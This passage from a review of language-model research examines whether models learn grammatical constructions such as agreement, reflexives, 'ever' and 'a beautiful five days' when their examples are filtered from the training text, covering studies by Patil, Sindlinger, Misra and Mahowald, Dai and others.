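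A stricter test would use only pairs of verbs that fit the same grammatical structures but mean different things, such as "freeze" and "burn", an example from Gillette and colleagues. Shuffling might do less harm than replacement on this test. That would suggest that word order helps models learn how to use a verb, while co-occurring words help them learn the rest of its meaning.

Padovani and colleagues tested models on minimal pairs from other kinds of text to check whether the pairs measured verb meaning. Accuracy was high only when the training and test text matched. They take this as evidence that the models had learned how verbs behave in the kind of text they were trained on. But most common verbs mean roughly the same thing on Wikipedia as they do at home, so accuracy on a good test of meaning should depend less on the kind of text. This suggests that the tests also measure familiarity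 with a particular style or set of topics.

Another problem is that shuffling separates neighbouring words as well as removing grammar, so a model may lose a familiar phrase like "tell me" without losing any knowledge of structure. A 2021 study by You and colleagues, which Padovani and colleagues discuss, suggests that nearby words can be useful without grammar. Simple models trained on speech to children could distinguish verbs that describe causing something to happen, like "break", from other verbs, and they did best when they used only a few words on either side. The researchers concluded that children might learn such distinctions without advanced grammar, but the study tested only 32 verbs.

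Padovani and colleagues also found that the models learned to choose verbs before they learned agreement. After one pass through the speech to children, GPT-2 chose the right verb almost 80 percent of the time, but the right agreement less than 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50. This fits the idea that much of its early success with verbs came from simpler patterns, but doesn't prove it, because a model could learn that "want" takes an object before it learns to make verbs agree with their subjects.

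The shuffled models were also at a disadvantage because they were tested on normal sentences, whose word order was unfamiliar to them, while the replacement models had trained on normal word order. This can't explain the whole pattern, because the shuffled models still beat the replacement models on nouns, but it could have made them look further behind on verbs. Testing the shuffled models on shuffled sentences as well would help. If they predicted verbs better there, that would mean unfamiliar word order had lowered their scores on the normal sentences.

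## Can a model learn a construction when its examples have been removed?

Small models can often learn a construction after its examples have been removed. In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) deleted examples of various constructions from the training text, and accuracy on those constructions fell by only about five percentage points on average. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and found drops as large as 44 points. But two of their four filters removed whole words from the corpus, which is a harsher test than removing a construction.

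### How a filter works

One of the filters in the 2024 study is the one from Jumelet's thesis, for subjects with a prepositional phrase attached. In "a sketch of lights appears", the parser links "appears" to its subject "sketch", "sketch" to its modifier "lights", and "lights" to the preposition "of". The filter deletes every sentence that contains this chain:

verb → subject noun → modifying noun → preposition

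| Sentence | Result | What a model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| A sketch of lights appears. | Deleted | |
| The sketch appears. | Kept | A verb agrees with its subject |
| She bought a sketch of lights. | Kept | A prepositional phrase can modify a noun |

To choose the right verb after "a sketch of lights" without a shortcut, a model trained on the remaining sentences (the filtered model) has to combine what it learned from the two kinds of sentence the filter kept.

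Patil and colleagues wrote 15 such filters for an 83-million-token Wikipedia corpus and trained 160 LSTMs and transformers, each with about 67 or 68 million parameters. Some filters remove a construction regardless of the words in it, while others remove it only when it involves words from a list.

| What the filter deletes | Test pair | Sentences deleted | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects with a prepositional phrase | A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 18.5% | Plain subjects, objects with such phrases |
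| Listed nouns as subjects | The dress / dresses crumples | 11.29% | Other subjects, the same nouns elsewhere |
| Listed verbs in the passive | Jeffrey's sons are insulted / smiled by Tina | 2.67% | Passives of other verbs |
| "Ever" and similar words after "only" | Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 0.09% | "Ever" after "not" and in questions |

Words like "ever" and "anymore", which linguists call negative polarity items, normally need a negative word, a question or something similar. For example, "I'm not playing anymore" is fine, but "I'm playing anymore" is odd in most kinds of English.

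### Mostly small losses

On tests of the constructions filtered out of their training data, transformers lost 4.6 points and LSTMs lost 5.4, scoring 68.8 and 66.7 percent. The difference between the architectures was not statistically significant, although the transformers were better at predicting ordinary text. These averages imply that the models trained on unfiltered text scored about 73 and 72 percent. Since guessing scores 50 percent, the transformers lost about a fifth of their advantage over guessing, and the LSTMs about a quarter.

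A few losses were much larger, and their size depended on the architecture. Trained without subjects like "a sketch of lights", LSTMs lost 23.2 points and transformers lost 7.9. Trained without examples of "ever" after "only", LSTMs lost 6.9 points and transformers lost 29.3. Patil and colleagues don't have an explanation for this reversal.

Accuracy also misses some of the effect of filtering, because it doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers the correct sentence. Filtering usually weakened this preference, but accuracy fell only where the natural model's preference was already weak. Removing a construction's examples can therefore make a model less confident with almost no loss in accuracy.

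For many filters, it's easy to guess what the models learned from instead, but for others it's hard. For example, English speakers reject "no actor arrived at at most six lakes", and models still did fairly well on such sentences after the filter had removed phrases like "at most six lakes" from object position. Misra and Mahowald reported in 2024 that models can also learn unusual phrases like "a beautiful five days" without examples. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes a way to search the remaining text for the sentences that help.

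### Learning the order of "these", "two" and "fluffy"

English speakers say "two fluffy dogs", not "fluffy two dogs". The adjective goes closest to the noun, then the numeral, then a demonstrative such as "these". Linguists connect this order to meaning, because "two" counts the fluffy dogs and "these" picks out the pair. In experiments with invented languages, people who have learned only phrases with one modifier tend to follow the same principle when they have to combine two.

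Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026), in *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences*, trained language models on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia. They rewrote sentences in which a noun had more than one modifier, instead of deleting them. For example, "these two dogs barked" would become "these dogs barked" and "two dogs barked". From the rewritten sentences, the model can still learn the words and how each one combines with a noun, but not which modifier comes first.

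The researchers then compared the normal order with the reversed order in 150 pairs. Models with 52, 110 and 350 million parameters preferred the normal order in 76, 73 and 70 percent of pairs, respectively. The preference was strongest for a demonstrative with a numeral (80 to 94 percent) and weakest for a demonstrative with an adjective, the combination for which people usually show the strongest preference. The main comparison is with chance, not with a model trained on natural text, so these figures don't show how much the rewriting reduced accuracy.

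Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld also looked for evidence that the rewriting had left behind. It would have missed sentences like "those two were very fast", where a demonstrative comes before a numeral without a noun. They found none, which is surprising in 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, and the search may have missed some. They did not separate articles from other modifiers, so phrases like "the two dogs" and "the fluffy dogs" presumably remained. A model that had learned to treat "these" like "the" could infer from those phrases that "these" comes first.

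Another possible explanation, that models simply put the words most strongly associated with a noun closest to it, doesn't seem to account for the result. Popadich and Steinert-Threlkeld measured association with pointwise mutual information, which is high when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. Adjectives averaged 3.24, numerals 2.59 and demonstratives 0.82, which matches the English order, but these scores didn't predict the models' preferences.

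### Teaching models an invented word

In *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) inserted invented words into the training text rather than removing examples from it. This let them choose exactly what evidence a model had about each word.

Suppose the invented word is "dax". The sentence "dax loves herself" is direct evidence that "dax" goes with "herself". "Dax helping the child loves herself" is indirect evidence, because it supports the same conclusion only if the reader can tell that "dax", not "the child", is the subject of "loves". Models learned from direct evidence, but for some phenomena they failed to learn from indirect evidence that people would probably find easy to use.

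This result makes the small losses in the 2024 filtering study harder to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that leftover local co-occurrences, rather than generalisation, may have kept the filtered models above chance. But the two experiments test different abilities. Patil and colleagues' models had to use test words they knew from millions of other sentences in a new arrangement, while Oba and colleagues' models had to infer from sentence structure how a new word behaves. A model could manage the first and fail at the second. Oba and colleagues tested only invented content words, such as nouns and verbs, and leave open whether larger models would do better.

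### Amounts of text that a child might hear

Linguists have long argued that children hear too few examples of some constructions to learn the rules from speech alone. This is known as the poverty of the stimulus argument. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoSH-Bench, a set of tests of how language models handle these constructions. The models were trained on corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, roughly the range that a child hears by age five, and about three quarters of the text was transcribed speech.

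The researchers deleted direct evidence for two constructions. The first was questions whose subject contains a relative clause, such as "Is the boy who is in the corner smiling?", which made up 0.22 percent of sentences. These questions show that the auxiliary at the front isn't simply the first one in the corresponding statement. The second was sentences with a reflexive, such as "herself", after at least two nouns or pronouns, which made up 0.067 percent. For comparison, the researchers put such sentences back at their natural rate in a second corpus with the same number of sentences.

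The table gives the transformers' accuracy in percent. The researchers did not make a filtered corpus of 100 million words because they considered that more than a young child hears.

| Training words | Questions, filtered | Questions, unfiltered | Reflexives, filtered | Reflexives, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55.7 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 53.4 |
| 30 million | 54.7 | 53.3 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
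| 50 million | 53.8 | 54.1 | 65.1 | 62.1 |
| 100 million | – | 51.9 | – | 73.1 |

Deleting the examples changed accuracy by at most three points, in no consistent direction. Yang and colleagues conclude that transformers can learn these constructions from indirect evidence, since even the filtered models trained on 10 million words beat chance. But on questions, the unfiltered models scored so close to chance (50 percent) that filtering could hardly have lowered their accuracy. The researchers also trained a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the previous four. On the filtered corpora, it scored between 57 and 61 percent on questions, higher than the transformer at every size. Beating chance on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned where the auxiliary comes from.

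The reflexive results are stronger, because the 5-gram model scored below chance on them. But the average combines two different scores. After training on 50 million filtered words, transformers got 80 percent on sentences like "the boy said the girl likes herself" but only 50 percent on sentences like "the boy said the girl's dad likes himself". In both examples, a model could choose the right reflexive by matching it to the nearest noun before the verb, so it could get even the higher score without knowing the rule.

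Some differences appeared where Yang and colleagues had deleted nothing relevant. English allows "When do you wanna laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", and transformers trained on filtered corpora scored 9 to 13 points higher on such pairs than those trained on the unfiltered corpus. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting other questions made "wanna" relatively more common, but they deleted less than 0.3 percent of all sentences, which could barely change its share. Scores on this test also varied across the three training runs, with a standard deviation of up to 14 points for these corpora, so chance may explain much of the gap.

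### Larger losses with more text

Sindlinger and colleagues filtered training data for a different reason: to evaluate influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affected a model's answer. They needed abilities that clearly depended on known training sentences, so they trained GPT-2 models with and without those sentences.

Each cell in the table gives accuracy before and after filtering, in percent.

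| Test | 68 million tokens | 130 million | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives such as "himself" | 58.1 → 61.7 | 59.6 → 56.9 | 74.7 → 30.5 | 75.0 → 49.9 |
| Words such as "ever" and "anymore" | 34 → 18 | 41 → 26 | 73 → 46 | 86 → 54 |
| "There are few / all cars" | 91.7 → 68.5 | 97.1 → 87.5 | 98.1 → 93.4 | 98.1 → 91.3 |
| "Which girls ran? / Which ran girls?" | 21.8 → 12.6 | 22.0 → 19.5 | 39.3 → 27.8 | 58.7 → 44.5 |

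At the two larger sizes, models trained on the filtered text scored around or below chance on everything except "there are". The drop in accuracy from filtering generally grew with the amount of text, but for reflexives it peaked at 44 points with 1.3 billion tokens, and for "there are" it shrank from 23 points to 7.

Part of the growth occurs simply because a model can't lose an ability it never had. With 68 million tokens, even the natural model scored only 58 percent on reflexives. On the "which" questions, the natural model was below chance until it had 5.6 billion tokens, so the drop from 39 to 28 percent can't be the loss of a learned rule.

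The filters are probably a bigger reason for the difference from the 2024 results. After grammar-based filters missed too many sentences with reflexives or words like "ever", Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence containing any of these words. The remaining text had no examples of "himself" or "anymore", so their models had to use unfamiliar words correctly with almost no evidence of how they work. Patil and colleagues removed "ever" after "only" but left it after "not", so their models only had to use a familiar word in a new place. Sindlinger and colleagues also chose phenomena that they thought a model was unlikely to learn from similar constructions, so larger losses were to be expected.

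The results also depend on the test and scoring method, especially the drop from 86 to 54. That drop comes from 100 pairs and one training run per corpus. The scoring method adds up the log probabilities of all the words in a sentence, which favours shorter sentences, and the correct sentence in these pairs is often longer because it contains an extra word such as "not". When the researchers divided by sentence length, the scores were 99 before filtering and 91 after. Neither method is clearly right, since dividing by length can let the filtered model choose the correct sentence for reasons unrelated to grammar.

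On BLiMP's own tests of "ever", the same filtering barely changed the score (72.2 percent before and 71.9 after). Sindlinger and colleagues rejected those tests because in some pairs only the wrong sentence contains the deleted word. One pair contrasts "many skateboards also roll" with "many skateboards ever roll", and a model that has never seen "ever" in training will reject the second sentence simply because the word is unfamiliar.

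The "which" questions are the best evidence that removing a construction can itself do substantial harm at this scale. Accuracy on them fell by 14 points regardless of the scoring method, although the filter used grammar and left the individual words in the corpus. But this result comes from one construction and one pair of models, and it doesn't show that models get worse at using indirect evidence as they train on more text. Testing that would require running narrow filters like those from 2024 on billions of tokens. This probably hasn't been done yet, since Sindlinger and colleagues describe their study as the largest of its kind so far.

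### Adding examples

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, added examples of constructions instead of removing them. They trained GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens of web text, found the nine BLiMP tests on which it scored below chance, and trained new models with extra examples of each construction. To add these, they replaced 1 percent of the corpus with documents written by a larger language model, which contained about 3,000 sentences with the target construction. A control model was trained with the same amount of generated text without a target construction.

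| Test | Web text only | With random generated text | With targeted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ever" must be within the reach of "only" | 20.9 | 17.0 | 69.4 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 37.2 | 44.7 | 78.9 |
| One of the tests of quantifiers with "there" | 23.4 | 12.6 | 51.8 |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8 | 25.2 | 44.2 |
| Reflexive after a relative clause | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.0 |

Eight of the nine scores improved, and the control rules out generated text in general as the cause. Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that a shortage of examples, not the architecture, had limited the model. But the improvement was often partial. Two of the eight scores stayed below 50 percent, and two others ended within about two points of it. The generated sentences also followed the same grammatical template as the test sentences, so a model could improve by learning the template without learning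 a more general rule.

A model can improve on some constructions with very few examples. About 30 examples raised accuracy on sentences like "it's herself who Karen criticized" from 37.2 to 72.3 percent, although the model trained on each one 20 times. Adding examples didn't always raise accuracy. On the test of "only" and "ever", accuracy was 41.9 percent with the smallest number of examples, 31.0 percent with ten times as many and 69.4 percent with a hundred times as many.

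The one test that didn't improve has sentences like "a lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves", where "Alice" is a nearby but wrong match for "themselves". Sindlinger and colleagues' natural model, trained on 1.3 billion tokens of ordinary text, scored 75 percent on the same test. The two studies used different corpora, but the comparison suggests that GPT-2 can learn to do well on this test, and that a larger amount of varied text helps more than a few thousand examples of the construction.

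Adding examples tests whether they are enough for a model to learn a construction, while deleting them tests whether they are necessary, and the answers can differ. Deleting the few natural examples of "it's herself who" from the web text would probably have lowered the model's performance only slightly, because it was doing badly even with them. Such a small drop would not have shown that the model had learned the construction from indirect evidence.

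### When filters make mistakes

A filter can miss sentences that it should delete, which leaves direct evidence in the corpus and makes the model seem better at generalising than it is. It can also delete sentences that it should keep, which may remove indirect evidence and make the model seem worse. Patil and colleagues and PoSH-Bench both use broad filters to miss fewer examples, even though such filters wrongly delete more sentences.

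Patil and colleagues report that their filters matched between 92 and 100 percent of the BLiMP sentences they were meant to cover. The rules therefore describe the test sentences well, but Wikipedia sentences are longer and harder to parse. The published rule for prepositional phrases may also have a gap, because it starts from a verb. In the annotation scheme they used, the main word of "the keys to the cabinet are rusty" is the adjective "rusty", and "are" depends on it. Taken literally, the rule would keep this sentence, even though it is direct evidence of the agreement being tested. The program may remove more sentences than the published rule describes.

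Sindlinger and colleagues checked their two grammar-based filters by hand on 100 candidate sentences each. The "there are" filter had a precision of 93 percent (the share of sentences it picked out that had the construction) and a recall of 78 percent (the share of sentences with the construction that it picked out). For the "which" questions, both figures were 62 percent. Most of the misses came from garbled text that the parser couldn't handle.

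If the filter's recall stays the same, the number of sentences it misses grows with the corpus, so the 5.6-billion-token corpus would contain about 80 times as many surviving "there are" examples as the 68-million-token one. This could explain why the loss on that test shrank as the corpus grew. Sindlinger and colleagues also suspect that surviving examples helped, along with the construction being easy to learn.

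Yang and colleagues checked a filtered corpus of about 1.5 million sentences. They read 1,000 of the roughly 11,000 sentences that might have contained the deleted kind of question and found none, so the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, or some 33 sentences. For reflexives, they read 1,000 of 5,700 candidates and found 6, which suggests about 34 in total.

They consider this negligible as a share of the corpus, but the number of examples may matter more than their share. Renduchintala and Bhatia gained 35 points from about 30 examples of a different reflexive construction, but 3,000 examples produced no gain for "healed themselves". How many sentences a filter can miss without affecting the result therefore seems to depend heavily on the construction.

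## Which cues in the remaining text do models rely on?

After researchers remove a construction's examples from the training data, models seem to rely partly on sentences with a related structure and partly on word patterns that have little to do with the construction. Either can raise a test score, so researchers need further experiments to find out which one a model used. In the old dispute about English questions, for example, researchers traced a model's success to two words.

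### Two words that picked the right question

In *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus* (2005), Reali and Christiansen argued that speech to children contains enough indirect evidence to favour "Is the man who is hungry eating?" over "Is the man who hungry is eating?". They trained a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, on mothers' speech to children under two. The recordings contained no questions of this kind, yet the model preferred the correct version in 96 of 100 test pairs. In an earlier report, *Reappraising Poverty of Stimulus Argument* (2003), the bigram model scored 95 percent, and a model that used the previous two words scored 92 percent.

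The bigram model estimated the probability of a word *w* after a word *v* by averaging two frequencies:

P(*w* | *v*) = ½ · count(*v w*) / count(*v*) + ½ · count(*w*) / *N*

Here *N* is the number of words in the corpus. The first term depends on how often *w* follows *v*. The second depends on how common *w* is overall, which keeps the estimate above zero for pairs that never occur.

Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, repeated the experiment, got 87 percent, and worked out which word pairs had decided the result. One test pair was "Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?". The two versions differ in only three word pairs each:

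| Version | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | who is: 13.5% | is crying: 0.004% | crying hurt: 0.003% |
| Incorrect | crying is: 0.72% | who crying: 0.004% | is hurt: 0.003% |

"Is crying" and "who crying" get the same estimate because neither occurs in the corpus and both end in "crying". "Crying hurt" and "is hurt" cancel out in the same way. That leaves "who is" against "crying is", which makes the correct sentence about 19 times as probable. (The paper's table says its figures are multiplied by 100,000, but they fit its word counts only if the factor is 1,000, as assumed here.)

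Every correct test sentence contained "who is" or "that is", and this word pair explained 80 of the 87 correct choices. But in the corpus, "who is" came only from questions like "Who is in there?" and "that is" only from statements like "That is a rose." The model succeeded because English happens to use "who" and "that" in relative clauses as well as in these sentences.

Kam and colleagues then removed the accidental cue by giving "who" and "that" a separate label wherever they introduced a relative clause, in both the corpus and the test. They also tried replacing these words with "the", and tested other questions that follow the same grammatical rule. The table gives percentages of test pairs.

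| Test | Correct | Incorrect | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kind of question | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Separate labels for relative "who" and "that" | 18 | 36 | 46 |
| "The" in place of relative "who" and "that" | 18 | 37 | 45 |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| Similar questions in Dutch | 32.5 | 55 | 12.5 |

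Without the cue, the bigram model's best score is 60 percent, even if each tie counts as half a success. Kam and colleagues concluded that anyone who claims a model learned from indirect evidence should identify that evidence. Their results don't show that a stronger model would fail too, since a bigram model cannot represent which verb belongs to the main clause.

### Agreement and nested clauses as cues

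In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) tested whether networks learn a structural rule or a shortcut when the training data fit both. They trained networks to copy statements from a small artificial version of English or turn them into questions. The networks copied statements like "the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak", but the training data left out the matching questions. In every training question, moving the main verb's auxiliary (the structural rule) gave the same result as moving the first auxiliary (the shortcut).

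To test whether networks use agreement as a cue, the researchers made two versions of the language. One used "can", "could", "will" and "would", which are the same for singular and plural subjects. The other used "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't", which have to match the subject even when another noun is closer. They trained six network designs on each version, with 100 random starting points per design, for 1,200 networks in all.

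All six designs were more likely to put the main verb's auxiliary at the front of the withheld questions when the language had agreement. The test used only sentences in which both auxiliaries matched the subject, so a network couldn't rule out the wrong one by its form. Even with agreement, only one design, a recurrent network called a GRU with an attention mechanism, strongly preferred the main auxiliary. Most of the LSTMs nearly always chose the first auxiliary, although one with a different starting point reached almost perfect accuracy.

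These scores cover only the first word of each question. The GRU with attention got the whole question right only about 3 percent of the time. In 24 percent of its outputs, it put the correct auxiliary at the front but deleted the other one, as in "could his newt who giggle could swim", a mistake that an earlier study did not observe in children. The networks had therefore learned at most part of the rule.

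Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, traced the structural rule to particular training sentences. They trained small transformers on the same question task and varied only the statements to be copied. When all of these statements had a relative clause inside the subject, the models strongly favoured the structural rule. When none did, all 50 training runs failed to learn it, but this failure is hard to interpret because the training data then contained no subjects like the ones in the test.

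A second task, on verb agreement, avoids this problem. The models were trained on sentences like "the keys to the cabinets are here", where the subject and the noun nearest the verb are both plural, and tested on sentences like "the keys to the cabinet are here". When only 5 percent of the training sentences had a relative clause in the subject, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinets are here", most models scored below chance. As that share rose to half, most succeeded. The relative clauses helped the models learn agreement across prepositional phrases, even though the training data already contained plenty of prepositional phrases.

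Results were less predictable when the training text mixed sentences that favoured different rules. In the question task, some runs ended near 100 percent and others near zero, while many kept switching between the two during training. Averaging a few runs can therefore hide that the models learned different rules.

### Learning "a beautiful five days"

Artificial languages let researchers control every cue, but natural text contains many more. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) looked for the cues that models use to learn phrases like "a beautiful five days". These phrases are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun, and a number normally comes before an adjective, as in "five beautiful days".

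The researchers used BabyLM, a 100-million-word collection of text, about as much as a child might encounter. They found 2,448 examples of the construction, in about 0.02 percent of the sentences, and trained models on the text with and without them. They trained each model three times. When they removed text, they repeated other sentences to keep the total number of tokens the same.

The test had 2,027 sentences that people had rated as clearly acceptable. A model passed an item only if it preferred the correct phrase to all four of these altered versions:

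| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | a whopping ninety pages |
| Number before adjective | a ninety whopping pages |
| No article | whopping ninety pages |
| No adjective | a ninety pages |
| No number | a whopping pages |

To keep common words from deciding the result, Misra and Mahowald divided the model's probability for a phrase by the probability based on word frequencies alone:

score = (1 / length) · log [P(phrase | preceding words) / P(phrase from word frequencies)]

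The model trained on the full corpus passed about 70 percent of the items, and the model trained without the construction passed 47 percent. Models that used only the previous one or three words passed none. A model that scored the five versions of each phrase at random would rank the correct one first 20 percent of the time, so the model trained without the construction was still well above chance. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent, which would be right if the four comparisons were independent, but all four involve the same correct phrase.

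The researchers also checked whether a model would learn any arrangement of these words equally well. They replaced the removed examples with phrases in an order that English doesn't allow, such as "ninety whopping a pages". A model trained on these passed only 37 percent of the items in a matching test of the new order, but about 43 percent of the items testing the normal construction, which it had never seen. The rest of the corpus evidently made the normal order easier to learn.

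A few missed examples probably don't explain this. The search pattern found 17 of 18 examples in a hand-checked set, and the one it missed appeared to contain a typo. The researchers also assumed they had missed 300 examples and added 300 wrongly ordered phrases to the training text to counteract them, but the results hardly changed. The filtered model also gave low scores to phrases like "a blue five pencils", as people do, so it had learned something about which adjectives fit.

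### Removing the related constructions too

Misra and Mahowald then tested four possible sources of the model's success by removing each one along with the construction itself:

| What they removed | Example | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| The same phrase after other determiners | the usual forty dollars | 15,781 |
| "A few", "a couple" and similar phrases | a few plums | 55,373 |
| These phrases and plural amounts treated as singular | 6 months is a long time | 62,744 |
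| Extra cases of "a" before an adjective | a whopping | 571,874 |

The last removal made adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an". In the original corpus, adjectives were about 14.6 times as common as numbers in that position. As a control, the researchers removed the same amount of random text that contained none of the suspected cues.

Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars" had almost no effect, although they look most like the missing construction. The other three removals lowered the scores of correct phrases much more than random removal did. Without "a few" phrases and singular amounts, the construction became 36.5 percent less likely on average. These cues could teach a model that English sometimes treats a plural amount as a single unit, as in "a beautiful five days".

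Balancing what follows "a" also had a large effect, but that cue is a simple fact about neighbouring words. Removing it was the only change that clearly affected a model using just the previous three words. The transformer therefore seems to have used both a surface statistic and something more abstract. The results reported for this experiment cover only the probability the models assigned to the correct phrases, not whether they began to prefer the incorrect ones.

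Removing the related constructions mattered much less when the researchers left the original 2,448 examples in the corpus. Models trained on the half of those examples with more varied words usually gave unseen phrases higher scores than models trained on the more repetitive half.

### Using influence functions to find the evidence

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which constructions might help. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, by Dai, Zhou and colleagues, uses influence functions to search the whole corpus without such guesses. The researchers studied the 15 phenomena from the filtered-corpus experiment, using the same Wikipedia text and models of the same size.

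The most direct way to measure a sentence's effect would be to retrain the model without it. With 2.44 million sentences and about 23 hours per training run, this would take one graphics processor roughly 6,400 years. An influence function estimates the effect from a single trained model:

*f*(θ without sentence *i*) − *f*(θ) ≈ (1/*N*) · *q*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*ᵢ

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, *N* is the number of training sentences, and *f* measures how badly the model does on a set of minimal pairs. The gradient *g*ᵢ describes how changing each parameter would affect the model's error on sentence *i*, and *H* is the curvature of the average training error at the current parameters. The product *H*⁻¹*g*ᵢ/*N* estimates how far the parameters would move if sentence *i* were missing. Multiplying it by *q*, the gradient of *f*, estimates the resulting change in *f*. A large positive result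 means that removing the sentence should make the model do worse on the minimal pairs.

The measure *f* has to change smoothly, which accuracy does not, so Dai and colleagues used the loss −log σ(*m*). Here *m* is the log probability of the correct sentence minus that of the incorrect one, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the model assigns both sentences the same probability, *m* is 0 and the loss is 0.69. At *m* = 3 the loss is 0.05, so pairs the model confidently gets right have little effect on the ranking.

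For a model with 67 million parameters, *H* would have about 4.5 quadrillion entries, so the researchers approximated it. They also adjusted for the size of each sentence's gradient so that a few unusual sentences wouldn't dominate. The formula is only a rough guide for neural networks, so the researchers then tested the results by retraining.

### Removing the 60,000 most influential sentences

For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues ranked the training sentences by influence and set aside those that matched the filter for direct evidence. They removed the top 60,000 of the rest, about 2.5 percent of the corpus, and trained a new model. They repeated this for five models with different starting points, and tested each on minimal pairs that hadn't been used for the ranking.

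Losing any 60,000 sentences could lower accuracy, especially if they are long or contain useful words. The main control therefore removed 60,000 other sentences, chosen at random but matched for length and average word frequency. Another control removed the sentences whose vocabulary was most similar to that of the test pairs, according to BM25, a standard measure used in search engines.

The table gives accuracy in percent on some of the tests.

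| Test | Full corpus | Random removed | Similar vocabulary removed | Influential removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That grocery store / stores | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 85.6 |
| A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear | 90.1 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| "More than" and "at most" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 40.1 |
| "Ever" after "only" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |
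| Should I ever join? / I should ever join. | 31.0 | 33.0 | 22.8 | 3.7 |

Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the matched random sentences did, for all 15 phenomena in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences were also fairly specific to each phenomenon. Removing those chosen for a different phenomenon lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.3 points.

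The corpus kept its direct examples of the construction throughout, so the experiment shows that other sentences help even when a model has those examples. It does not show which sentences a model uses when it has none. Models without direct examples may rely on different sentences, since Misra and Mahowald found that related constructions mattered more after the direct examples were removed.

For five common phenomena, Dai and colleagues also removed 60,000 direct examples, which hurt accuracy less than removing the influential sentences. On the phenomenon tested with phrases like "a sketch of lights", accuracy stayed at 90 percent. But they chose the direct examples at random, not by influence, and removed only 13 percent of the direct evidence for that phenomenon, so the comparison doesn't show that direct evidence is less useful per sentence.

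### Shared structure and shared vocabulary

The influential sentences resembled the tests more in structure than in vocabulary. Their average BM25 score, which measures word overlap, was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the matched random sentences. To measure structure, the researchers counted how many of a filter's structural conditions each sentence met. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has a reflexive that matches a subject but lacks the relative clause that would make it direct evidence for one of the reflexive tests. On this count, the influential sentences scored 1.3 to 62 times as high as the random ones, with a median of 4.7.

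These ratios aren't directly comparable. Few random sentences meet the conditions for a rare construction, so a small increase can produce a large ratio, whereas most sentences share some common words with the test. The structural measure also covers only 11 of the 15 phenomena, and for four of those 11, its only condition is a certain kind of word or a question mark. For example, in the test of "ever" after "only", any sentence containing "only" counts as structurally similar.

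Retraining gives better evidence that shared words alone explain little of the influential sentences' effect. Removing the sentences with the most similar vocabulary usually left accuracy within two points of the result for random removal. The main case where accuracy fell further was "Should I ever join?", where it was about 10 points lower than with random removal. Shared words could still matter in particular combinations.

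### A general rule or a weaker cue?

These results could mean that models learn general rules from many constructions. The influential sentences for two phenomena in the same grammatical category overlapped by 11.7 percent on average, compared with 5.8 percent for phenomena in different categories. Grouping the phenomena by this overlap recovered three of the five categories with more than one member, including subject–verb agreement and reflexives. A model that had learned a separate trick for each test would be less likely to show this pattern.

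But similar tests can also share shortcuts. The largest effects between phenomena were for "that grocery store" and the same construction with an adjective, such as "those lucky guys", whose influential sentences overlapped by 38 percent, unsurprisingly for such similar tests. The influential sentences for a reflexive test and an agreement test from different categories overlapped by 14.1 percent, probably because both tests use relative clauses.

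The models may instead have learned from weaker cues, or even direct examples, that the filters left behind. For example, "It is not positioned to compete with those products" shows that "those" takes a plural noun, but it counted as indirect evidence for agreement between words like "those" and their nouns because "products" wasn't on the filter's list. Patil and colleagues designed this filter to test whether a model could extend a construction to new nouns, so success on it is evidence of that ability, not of learning the construction without examples. Dai and colleagues didn't check by hand how many direct examples the filters had missed.

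Scores far below chance also fit the weaker-cue explanation. A model that had lost a rule should score around 50 percent, but models trained without the influential sentences scored 6.3 percent on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized" and 3.7 percent on sentences like "Should I ever join?". They strongly favoured the wrong sentences. In the second case, ordinary questions without "ever" could make "Should I" more likely at the start of a sentence, so removing them could favour "I should" without affecting what the model has learned about "ever". Dai and colleagues acknowledge that removal may have changed the models' preferences for the sentence templates used in the test.

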